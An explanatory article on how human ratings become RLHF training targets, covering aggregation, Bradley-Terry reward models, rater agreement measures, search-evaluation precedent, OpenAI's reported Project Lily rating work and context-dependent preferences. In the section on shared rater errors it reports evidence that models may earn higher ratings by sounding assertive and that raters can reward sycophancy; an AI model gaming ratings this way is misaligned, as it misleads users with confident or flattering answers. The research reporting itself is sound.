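# How people's ratings of AI outputs vary with purpose, taste and chance, and what this means for alignment data

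## How human ratings become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a generative model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when they have no formula for a good output, such as a helpful answer or an attractive picture. Most people can still look at two pictures and pick one. The people who make these judgments are called raters, or annotators in many papers. Developers collect many judgments, fit a second model that predicts them, and then train the first model to produce outputs with a high predicted rating.

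Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the modern form of the method to a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between recorded clips of play. Researchers applied the idea to language models from 2019 on, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, established the procedure that others copied. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found it still unclear how to collect and use feedback well, especially where preferences are highly subjective. Raters often disagree about the same output, and the usual training procedure merges their judgments into one score.

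### One prompt, four images

Suppose the developer of an image generator has the model produce four images, W, X, Y and Z, from the prompt "a mountain lake at dawn". Two raters score each image from 1 to 5.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second rater | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

Aggregation merges several raters' judgments into one label or score, and its simplest form is taking the mean. The mean loses information about how individual raters judged the images. Image Y now scores half a point higher than image X, although the second rater scored them equally.

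Most developers train on comparisons rather than on scores. They can show a rater two outputs and ask which is better, or derive comparisons from scores, for example by pairing the best-rated output with a randomly chosen lower one. Some interfaces also ask how much better. Anthropic's early work on its assistant Claude used an eight-step scale that did not allow ties, but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced each answer to a win or a loss before training. Users of image generators often do the rating themselves. Midjourney shows several images for each prompt, and companies of this kind feed the user's pick back into training. The pick depends on what the user wanted the picture for, which a record of the pick alone does not show.

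A preference dataset is the collection of human judgments used for training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) represents each record as a triple of the prompt, the preferred output and the rejected output. The triple has no field for the rater, the intended use or the date. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the record.

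Suppose ten raters compare Y with Z, and seven choose Z. The developer can keep all ten records, store the 70% share (a soft label), or take a majority vote and record a single win for Z. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent training projects take the majority vote and treat the split as noise. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, add that the major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or publish only the merged label, so anyone who downloads them can't see splits like this one. The chipmaker NVIDIA first released its HelpSteer2 dataset with only the mean of five raters' scores and published the individual scores later.

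Such splits are common. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples. It attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to simple errors, such as misreading an instruction or clicking the wrong button. That figure does little to explain the rest. A rater can follow the instructions, click the intended button and still give an answer they would not give again the next day.

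### The reward model

The next step is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by adding a small final layer that produces this number. To connect the number with human choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

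Here A and B are any two outputs for the same prompt. If their scores are equal, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction because only the gaps matter, so a score has no meaning by itself.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. For each record the developer computes the loss

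−log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and changes the model's parameters to make the total smaller. A record that the model gets right by a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the total, and one that it gets wrong by the same gap adds 2.13. For InstructGPT OpenAI did this with comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

Because r depends only on the prompt and the output, using it means assuming that all raters share one standard. If raters differ, it would be natural to write r₁(A) for the first rater, r₂(A) for the second, and so on. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) likewise starts with a separate choice probability for each rater, then shows how the standard procedure removes the differences by averaging these probabilities into a pooled win rate and fitting one r to that average.

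In the example, the pooled win rate of Z over Y is 0.7, which a reward gap of log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, reproduces. Two quite different groups of people would produce that win rate, and therefore the same reward model. In one group every rater picks Z seven times in ten, while in the other seven out of ten raters always pick Z and the remaining three always pick Y.

Halpern and colleagues criticise the usual reading, which treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting judgements as noisy observations of a shared truth. That reading fits the first group but not the second, where they prove that fitting r amounts to holding a vote under a particular rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that pooled comparisons do not yield a neutral "human preference", because the fitted score depends on which comparisons the developers sampled, how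 they modelled the labels and which loss they chose. Still, Lambert calls the formula an approximation that often works well, and its critics grant that the method has succeeded on tasks where raters largely agree.

### Training against the score

With the reward model in place, the human raters drop out of the process. The generator produces outputs for a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 in the case of InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, developers subtract a penalty that grows as the generator drifts away from its starting point. In the idealised case the result has a simple form:

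new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(β · r)

The constant β controls how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the generator at first makes Y-like and Z-like pictures equally often. With β = 1, the score gap of 0.85 changes even odds to 7 to 3, so the generator produces Z-like pictures 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who chose Z. With β = 5, the odds become (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, and more than 98% of the pictures are Z-like, even though only seven raters in ten preferred Z. This is a good result if the three who chose Y did so by mistake, but if they wanted something that Y offered and Z did not, they have almost no chance of getting it.

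The steps are the same for pictures and text. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes them for diffusion models, which include many image generators. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the generator directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the difficulty remains, because the calculation still implicitly uses a single reward difference.

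### What people still rate in 2026

RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and programming, developers rely heavily on automatic checks, which reward a model when its answer matches the known result or its code passes the tests. For other tasks, they often have another language model judge the outputs, sometimes against a written list of criteria for that prompt. Price is a large part of the reason. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent.

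Developers still use human ratings where no automatic check exists, such as for tone, style, helpfulness and the details of how a product should behave. NVIDIA has trained several of its Nemotron models on a mixture of human preferences and AI feedback. Some studies support sending the hard cases to people and the rest to an AI judge. People also compare finished models on public sites such as Arena, where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. The amount of human preference data used to train the leading commercial models is not public, though Lambert reports that companies across the industry regard such data as a major advantage over competitors.

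Replacing human raters with an AI judge leaves open whose standard applies. Xu and colleagues observe that these judges often have to name one winner even when people's preferences differ. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has the reverse. "Noise" is a broad term here, and how much of the disagreement between human raters counts as noise is disputed.

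### Measuring agreement

Researchers who collect ratings usually report how far the raters agreed. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means raters disagree more than they would by chance. For scores on a numerical scale with equal steps (interval data), disagreement is the squared difference between two scores, so scores of 1 and 4 count as nine times the disagreement of scores of 3 and 4.

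The two raters of the lake pictures gave 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 3, 4. Their squared differences are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the observed disagreement is the mean, 0.25. The expected disagreement is the mean squared difference between every pair of the eight scores, regardless of which image each score belongs to. The squared differences of the 28 pairs add up to 79, and 79 / 28 is about 2.82. Alpha is 1 − 0.25 / 2.82, or about 0.91. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard data below that.

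If a different second rater scores the same images 2, 4, 1, 3, the observed disagreement rises to 2.5, the expected disagreement is 2.86, and alpha drops to about 0.13. By the usual rule, the researcher should discard these ratings. But the new rater may have carefully judged the images as phone backgrounds, where a busy image hides the icons, while the first rater was choosing a print for the wall. Or the new rater may dislike the saturated colours that the first rater loves, or may have clicked through the task without much thought. The same eight scores fit all three explanations. Alpha measures the size of the disagreement, not its cause, and its calculation doesn't use information about which rater gave which score.

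### Purpose, taste and chance

Ratings of the same song can vary with purpose, taste and chance. Someone gives a slow piano piece 5 out of 5 for falling asleep and 2 out of 5 for a morning run. The scores differ because of purpose, the use the rater has in mind, which some researchers call the motivational context. A friend who hates the piano rates the piece lower for either use, this year and next, because of lasting taste. Lasting values have the same effect when people judge, for example, whether a joke is offensive. A third listener has no particular opinion and answers 3 on Monday, then 4 on Thursday because the song before it was dull. This change is due to chance, meaning it depends on the moment of asking and would not reliably recur.

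Asking the same person the same question twice shows how much their ratings vary by chance. Asking them to judge the same outputs for a different use shows the effect of purpose, as in a 2024 experiment whose raters judged generated images for three uses. If people have the same use in mind and repeat their answers when asked again, their remaining disagreement comes from taste or values. These causes can also mix, since the friend who dislikes the piano may still find this piece the least bad one to fall asleep to. An ordinary preference dataset has one anonymous judgment per pair and no stated use, so it allows none of these comparisons.

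Researchers and developers have taken four views of the variation, and each explains the three raters who chose Y differently. If each output has one correct rating, which raters report with some error, then the three were mistaken, and more raters or clearer instructions would correct for the error. If a rating depends on what the output is for, the three may have had another use in mind and chosen correctly for that use. If people differ in lasting tastes and values, the three would choose Y again next month, and a model that serves only the other seven fails them. If many ratings record no settled preference, some of the three had no opinion before they were asked and could as easily have chosen Z.

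## The view that there is one standard of quality and disagreement is error

Suppose image Z really is a better picture of a mountain lake at dawn than image Y, and the three raters who chose Y were careless or overlooked a flaw in it. As a formula, this view is

rating = true quality + error.

The assumption of a single quality standard is hard to believe as a literal claim about pictures, but it has many advantages as a working rule for people who build models.

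### The case for a single standard

People agree that some outputs are plainly worse than others. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers rate pairs of answers from language models. As a check on attention, they sometimes swapped in an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. Two answers to the same prompt are usually much closer in quality, but people clearly share a standard when the difference is this large.

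Raters can disagree even when there is a right answer. Other crowdworkers in the same study marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error. On Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement for which 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.94 on whether the answer refused the request but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. A statement of fact is true or false no matter who reads it. The raters probably agreed less about facts because checking them takes more work than spotting a refusal. Simple slips explain only a minority of the disagreements in the analysis that Xu and colleagues cite, but a defender of the single standard can reply that many of the raters in the other cases didn't check.

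If errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, averaging tends to cancel them. The typical error of a mean of n ratings is the typical error of one rating divided by the square root of n. With a typical error of 1 point on a five-point scale, the mean of four ratings is off by about 0.5 and the mean of a hundred by about 0.1. Majority votes also become more reliable as raters are added. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of picking the better of two pictures, a majority of five raters is right 84% of the time and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. If Z is better, the expected split among ten such raters is seven votes to three in its favour. If Y and Z were equally likely to be better before the vote, that split makes the odds that Z is better (0.7 / 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. Under these assumptions, the majority label that looked wasteful in the lake example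 is a sensible summary of the evidence.

A developer also has to choose some default behaviour, even though people may want different things. When a chatbot has no information about the user, it still has to either answer a medical question or decline, and either use emojis or leave them out. A written standard lets the developer choose these defaults deliberately and apply them consistently.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

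Imposing a standard on raters because a default is needed is different from believing that they already share one. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) turns this distinction into advice for dataset builders. Prescriptive annotation discourages raters from using their own judgment and trains them to apply one belief that the dataset's creators have written down. Descriptive annotation encourages raters to answer from their own beliefs, so that the dataset records the range of those beliefs.

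Röttger and colleagues illustrated the contrast with an experiment on hate speech. A prescriptive task might ask whether a post attacks any group listed in the guidelines, while a descriptive task might ask whether the rater personally finds the post hateful. A rater who finds a post hateful but sees that it attacks no listed group should answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

Whether to use prescriptive or descriptive annotation depends on what the dataset is for. Prescriptive annotation suits a developer who wants a model to apply one rule consistently, for example in a filter that enforces a platform's policy. Descriptive annotation suits someone who wants to survey opinions or build a model that predicts how different people would judge. The choice also affects how to interpret an agreement score such as Krippendorff's alpha. In a prescriptive task, a low score means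 that the guidelines are unclear or that raters are misapplying them, and the developer should fix the problem. In a descriptive task, the same score may be a finding about how much people's opinions differ.

Röttger and colleagues complain that dataset creators have acknowledged raters' subjectivity but rarely managed it, resulting in partly subjective datasets that serve no clear use. An instruction to "pick the better picture" can produce such a dataset. Some raters will guess what the developer wants and others will report what they like, and the dataset won't record who did which.

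Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort tasks by how much they depend on the rater's own beliefs. Counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Classifying an image leaves some room for reasonable disagreement because the image may be ambiguous. Identifying sexist language depends on the rater's background and experience, but Kraus and Kroll argue that even there, some of the disagreement comes from fatigue or unclear instructions. They recommend practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot study, after which the researchers examine each disagreement and ask whether a clearer task would remove it. The disagreement that remains is more likely to reflect what raters believe.

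Kraus and Kroll also retell a story about researchers at UCLA who classified television programmes by their violence and concentrated on getting raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur clips, in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. The labels failed because the study was meant to represent how viewers see television. A broadcaster with its own rule about showing people get hurt might have found the same labels usable. High agreement shows that raters applied a rule consistently, but it may not be the rule the developer needed.

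### The precedent from search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines faced the same problem decades before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings. They compare systems on a test collection of documents, search topics and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. The best-known collections come from TREC, a series of evaluation workshops run by NIST, the US standards institute. Assessors write the topics, the competing systems retrieve documents for them, and the assessors judge a pool of the systems' top-ranked documents. Critics objected that a ranking of systems based on such personal judgments could not be trusted.

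Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested the objection by having two more assessors from NIST's group of 14 judge each topic in the TREC-4 collection again. According to Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, the new assessors saw up to 200 documents per topic that the original assessor had called relevant and 200 that the original assessor had rejected, and marked each as relevant or not.

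The assessors disagreed a great deal. Voorhees measured overlap, the number of documents that all the assessors in a comparison marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. If two assessors each mark 60 documents and have 40 in common, the overlap is 40 / 80, or 0.5. Her values ran from 0.301 to 0.494, according to *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), which repeated the measurement on a smaller collection. She also graded one assessor's choices against another's, as if the first were a search engine. From this she derived a practical upper limit for any system, 65% precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) at 65% recall (the share of relevant documents retrieved). Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, quote her reason, that this is "the level at which humans agree with one another".

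She then asked whether any of this changed which systems won. With three sets of judgments for each of 48 topics, a researcher can pick one assessor per topic in 3⁴⁸ ways, and each combination gives a complete set of judgments that a real evaluation could have used. Voorhees ranked the TREC-4 systems under different combinations and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

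The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The mean was 0.938 according to a slide from NIST, so about 97% of pairs kept their order. Parry and colleagues list 0.890 for the study, which would mean that almost 95% did. The result also held for other sets of queries, other measures of effectiveness and judgments made by groups.

A simple model explains how people can disagree so much and still produce nearly the same ranking. Suppose that the score of a search system on a topic is

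score = system's quality + assessor's leniency + remainder.

A lenient assessor might give two systems 0.30 and 0.25, and a strict one 0.20 and 0.15. Leniency cancels when the two systems are compared, and averaging over many topics shrinks the assessor's remaining effect on the comparison. In the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees stresses that absolute scores change with the assessor and that only comparisons are stable.

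Later results fit the model. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024), a language model replaced the human assessors for 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. The human assessors were stricter than the language model, but the two rankings correlated highly. Rankings vary more when there are fewer topics. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) compared original and second assessors on only 28 combinations of topic and language, and some of its correlations were much weaker, though every tau was above 0.5. The closest parallel to rating a chatbot's answers is TREC's 1999 question-answering contest. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* reports that in that contest, rankings based on a single judge had an average tau of 0.956 with rankings based on the reconciled judgments of three.

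### When the stability carries over to generated outputs

This precedent best supports the single-standard view when a developer wants to know which of two models is better overall. If the models differ clearly in quality and raters judge them on many varied prompts, the raters' individual quirks should mostly cancel out. A company choosing between last year's chatbot and this year's probably doesn't need to worry that two raters disagree about a particular poem.

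The argument fails when raters' preferences match a consistent difference between the models. For example, one image generator might make vivid, crowded pictures and another plain ones. A rater who loves saturated colour will favour the vivid generator on nearly every prompt. In the formula above, this preference is part of the remainder, but it no longer shrinks with more prompts because it favours the same generator each time. A different group of raters could reverse the ranking.

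Search researchers also defined relevance narrowly. Voorhees lists the method's assumptions, including that relevance is roughly a match of topic, that all relevant documents are equally desirable, and that the user's need stays the same. A photograph for a phone background and one for a living-room wall can both match the topic "mountain lake" perfectly. This definition leaves out much of what people want from a generated picture, so the stability of relevance rankings is weaker evidence about those preferences.

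TREC-4 assessors also had a fairly full description of what the imagined searcher wanted. According to Parry and colleagues, a topic in the collections Voorhees studied had a title, a description and a longer narrative, together almost 90 words on average. They repeated her experiment on a 2019 collection whose queries averaged about eight words with no explanation, which is closer to what people type into a chatbot. Two of eight retrieval researchers judged each topic afresh on a four-grade scale. Overlap fell to 0.15, from the 0.36 that Parry and colleagues list for Voorhees, but tau was 0.897. The missing explanations may account for some of the fall, but the newer collection also had much shorter documents and more grades, and longer descriptions did not reliably go with higher agreement in the older studies they tabulate.

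Rankings can stay the same even when the query leaves a lot unsaid, but in some evaluations of language models, the winner changed once raters received context about the user.

The precedent is much less reassuring for training. A ranking of systems averages over all the judgments, but a reward model has to score individual outputs, and Voorhees found that judgments of individual items were unstable. If the errors in those judgments are random, fitting one reward model to thousands of records averages out many of them, but it also averages out differences of purpose.

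### Project Lily

OpenAI currently combines a written standard with some guesswork about purpose. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a September article on the news site 404 Media, reported from leaked documents that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise its replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

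According to the French technology site Clubic, the contractor reads a user's prompt, sums up in one sentence what the user is trying to achieve, and compares four answers from ChatGPT. They have to note at least three points on which the answers match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI wants. Then they score each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

Much of this rating work is prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply set rules rather than their own taste. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives an example in which ChatGPT may write that it "found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to...". A contractor who likes the chef phrasing should still mark the answer down. One contractor complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. If so, two careful raters could score the same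 answer differently because they applied different versions of the rules, and retraining them would not help.

The purpose is harder to prescribe. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, contractors also see a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, which can include personal context. That should help, but the contractor still has to infer the purpose. Given the prompt "write a few words about my father", one contractor might think of a birthday card and another of a funeral. Both could follow every rule about tone and emojis and still disagree sharply about which of the four answers deserves a 7. If OpenAI keeps the one-sentence summary beside the score, it can trace the disagreement to its source, whereas the disagreement would look like error if it kept only the score.

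Search evaluation has a similar gap between the person who needs the information and the person who judges the results. According to Al Harbi (2016), researchers have found that secondary assessors, who judge documents for topics someone else wrote, differ in their relevance judgments. A written topic statement narrows the gap, and a Project Lily contractor has to write their own version.

### Errors that raters share

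Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from rater to rater. A fuller version of the opening formula is

rating = true quality + shared bias + individual error.

If each rater has a random error of 1 point and all raters share an upward bias of 0.4, the mean of a hundred ratings has a random error of about 0.1 but is still 0.4 too high. Adding a thousand raters would reduce the random error but not the bias. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the bias either, because it shifts all their ratings by the same amount. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, notes that annotators may all agree on a judgment and all be mistaken.

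Hosking and colleagues found a bias of this kind in how people judge facts. They gave language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, a second marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models actually made, so the three researchers checked 300 of the examples themselves for each type of error.

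Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with no instruction about tone, whereas the researchers' own check found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are imperfect, since they could see the tone of an answer as they checked it. But bias in their labels could produce this result by itself only if it ran in the opposite direction to the crowdworkers' bias.

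Assertiveness also correlated with overall ratings (0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. The worry is that a model could score higher in training by sounding more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality, but the two models also differed in other ways.

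The finding is compatible with there being a correct answer, since crowdworkers can only be biased about facts if there are facts for them to get wrong. But it undermines the inference from "most raters agree" to "most raters are right". A defender of the single standard can accept this and ask for better raters, and Hosking and colleagues suggest a trained, well-paid pool or more careful aggregation. Written guidelines can also work against a bias once the developer knows about it. According to the documents that Cox saw, contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, while raters who like flattery would otherwise reward sycophancy.

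The remedy works only if someone checks for the fault. Tom's Hardware reports that Project Lily's contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, and infers that other teams probably do. Clubic adds that the contractors take extra care with medical, legal and financial answers that lack sources. A confident mistake on another subject could still score highly for style, which would be misleading if OpenAI treated that score as a measure of overall quality.

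Later search research found that a shared standard can also mislead when developers use the same judgments for years. When Parry and colleagues collected new judgments for the 2019 collection, most systems kept their places in the ranking, but some dropped substantially. Commercial language models and systems trained to imitate them were particularly unstable. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers had gradually fitted their systems to the original assessors' opinions, though their experiment doesn't establish the cause. They also scored human assessors as if they were search systems and put a reasonable upper limit for systems' scores at about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The leading systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above the limit might only have learned to agree with the original assessors more closely than another competent person would.

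## The view that a rating depends on what the output is for

A request for a picture of a mountain lake leaves open what the picture is for. On this view, raters often disagree because each of them fills in the purpose differently. As a formula,

rating = how well the output serves the purpose the rater has in mind + error.

The ten raters who split over images Y and Z might have agreed if the developer had told them what the picture was for. On this view, an output can have one correct rating for each purpose, and raters can still get it wrong, but the prompt alone doesn't determine the correct rating.

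Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, connect this view to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic value judgments. A judgment is basic if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. Pitis and colleagues think that many comparisons, perhaps most, require non-basic judgments. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the reader is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the reader lives. They note that raters typically agree on only about 65% of comparisons when such details are missing.

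If the view is right, raters who know the purpose should agree more often than raters who have to guess it. Changing the purpose should also sometimes reverse a person's preference between the same two outputs.

### Simulated work tasks

Researchers who study how people use search engines have long had to decide what purpose to give their participants. In the tradition behind TREC, assessors judge documents against a fixed topic. Borlund (2003), in *The IIR evaluation model*, objects that this treats the searcher's need as static and fully expressed by the query, while real searchers learn as they go and change their minds about what they need. Researchers could instead let participants search for whatever they personally need, but each would then do a different task, making systems hard to compare.

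Borlund and Ingwersen (1997), in *The development of a method for the evaluation of interactive information retrieval*, proposed a compromise called the simulated work task situation, a short cover story that explains why someone needs information but leaves the participant to work out what to look for. In one example, participants imagine that they plan to look for a job in industry after graduating and want to know what qualifications employers will expect. Each participant interprets the story in their own way and judges whether the documents would help in that situation. Everyone gets the same story, so the results remain comparable.

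Borlund tested whether people treat an invented need like a real one. Her participants searched for both kinds, and statistical tests found no difference in how they searched. The result depended on the story used to present the invented need. Participants behaved most naturally when the story suited them, although a very interesting topic could partly make up for a situation they found hard to relate to. She recommends tailoring the stories to the participants, testing them in a pilot study, and including some of the participants' own needs for comparison.

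Other researchers did not always follow this advice. *A study of the use of simulated work task situations* (Borlund, 2016) reviewed 67 publications and found that researchers failed to tailor tasks to participants and neglected participants' own needs. Chatbot evaluations have the same problem when a language model invents the purpose.

### Contextualized evaluations

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to chatbots. One example is the question "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness might please many readers but would be unacceptable for people with certain health conditions, so a rater who knows nothing about the user has to imagine who is asking.

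To find out how common such questions are, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models, mostly from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). It labelled about 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as missing essential information and 2% as ambiguous. Some queries got more than one label. The 76% overstates the problem, because a request to summarise recent work on mRNA allows many good answers even if everyone knows what the summary is for. A stricter count is the 1,881 queries (53%) that three language models all classified as needing more context.

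Malaviya and colleagues represented the context as follow-up questions with answers. For a query about making a first pumpkin pie, the questions covered dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available. Language models wrote about nine questions per query, along with possible answers. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers described a consistent user. In a check on 154 queries, people judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

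The experiment had three settings: neither the models nor the raters saw the context, which is the usual setup; only the raters saw it; or both saw it. In each setting, three people judged the responses to each of 100 queries for each of three pairs of models, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. All six models date from 2024. The table gives the percentage of human judgments that matched the majority judgment on the same query.

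| Who saw the context | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.7 | 66.0 | 71.3 |
| Raters only | 75.0 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
| Models and raters | 76.0 | 74.7 | 74.3 |

Agreement rose in every column, mostly by 3 to 5 points. Only the largest rise, 8.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, was statistically significant. In that comparison, the answers had changed as well as the information given to raters. Malaviya and colleagues also used panels of five AI judges, whose agreement rose by 3 to 11 points, and every rise was significant.

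These percentages overstate agreement because they are not corrected for chance. Three people flipping coins to choose between two answers would average 75%, since they would all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. If they could also pick a tie at random, the average would be 63%. The human raters' margin over chance depends on how often they called a tie, but it was modest at best, even with the context. Five AI judges choosing by coin flip would average 69%. The actual judges scored 64 to 73% without the context and 75 to 81% with it, so the context seems to have helped them more clearly than it helped the human raters.

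The raters who saw the context also had a different task. Before giving an overall preference, they marked whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer. The AI judges had instructions to choose the response that incorporated more of the context. Two raters who just count ticks will often agree, whether or not they have thought about what the user needs. When one response satisfied more of the follow-up answers than the other, human agreement was 77 to 83%. Raters who saw the context also gave style, tone or length as their reason less often, which the checklist could also explain. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some raters the context without the checklist.

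The context also changed which models human raters preferred. Without it, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash on 49% of the queries that had a clear majority and GPT-4o on 40%, with ties on the rest. When both models and raters had the context, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. Gemma and Jamba also swapped places, while Claude stayed ahead of Llama. But no human ranking changed when only the raters saw the context. The rankings changed when the models wrote new answers, so GPT-4o and Gemma may have been better at following the extra details. Gemini's original lead over GPT-4o was also small, about 40 wins to 33, and could easily be due to chance.

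The AI judges did change the winner in all three pairs when they alone saw the context, though Claude and Llama had been nearly tied without it. People's preferences may have shifted in both directions and cancelled out in the totals. The study can't show whether this happened, because it assigned raters to settings at random instead of asking the same person to judge the same pair with and without the context.

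When nobody states a purpose, the model in effect responds as if one had been given. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited various imagined users. The answers seemed to suit Western, middle- to high-income, and young or middle-aged users best. Human ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for economic situation, so the finding about income is weakly supported.

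### Utility that depends on intent

The reward model described earlier gives an output one score, r, for a given prompt. Pitis and colleagues replace it with a utility u(i, A), the value of output A to someone with intent i. The formula for choices keeps its shape:

P(A preferred to B, given i) = sigmoid(u(i, A) − u(i, B)).

A prompt only partly reveals the intent, so the rater has to infer the rest. Let x be the prompt and z some further context, such as "for a phone background". The utility of an output for the prompt alone is then an average over the possible contexts, weighted by how likely each is:

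u(x, A) = Σ p(z | x) · u((x, z), A), summed over the contexts z.

Suppose that picture Z beats picture Y by 2 units of utility as a wall print and loses to it by 2 as a phone background. If 70% of the people who send this prompt want a wall print and the rest want a phone background, Z's average advantage is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.8. Z is therefore the better default, although it is the wrong picture for the other 30%. Fitting an ordinary reward model to pooled comparisons combines the contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count instead of computing this average.

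Pitis and colleagues then ask where a reward model's errors come from. Let D(c) be the true advantage of one output over another in the user's actual context c, and let D′ be the reward model's estimate of that advantage. If the model guesses that the context is g, its error satisfies

|D(c) − D′(g)| ≤ |D(c) − D′(c)| + |D′(c) − D′(g)|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it were given the correct context. The second is the change in its prediction from inferring the wrong context. Say the user wants a phone background, so the true advantage of Z is −2. The model estimates −1.5 for a phone background and +1.8 for a wall print, and it infers that the user wants a wall print. Its error is 3.8, of which 0.5 comes from the error in its estimate for phone backgrounds and 3.3 from inferring the wrong use. Asking the user what the picture is for would remove the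 3.3, while collecting more comparisons of phone backgrounds could reduce only the 0.5.

There is a more general version for a model that spreads its guess over several contexts:

error ≤ Σ p(z | x) · |D(z) − D′(z)| + Σ |D′(z)| · |p(z | x) − p′(z | x)|,

where p′ is the model's estimate of how likely each context is. If the model knows both advantages exactly but thinks that half the users want each kind of picture, it predicts an average advantage of 0 instead of 0.8. The first sum is zero, and the second is 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the whole error comes from misjudging what people want the picture for.

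More detailed contexts make preferences easier to predict but are harder to guess. In the extreme case, the context is "the preferred response is A", which leaves nothing to predict, but guessing that context is as hard as predicting the preference without any context. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off is smooth between no context and this extreme. They suggest that developers might do better to pay people to specify the context of an ambiguous prompt than to rank answers to it.

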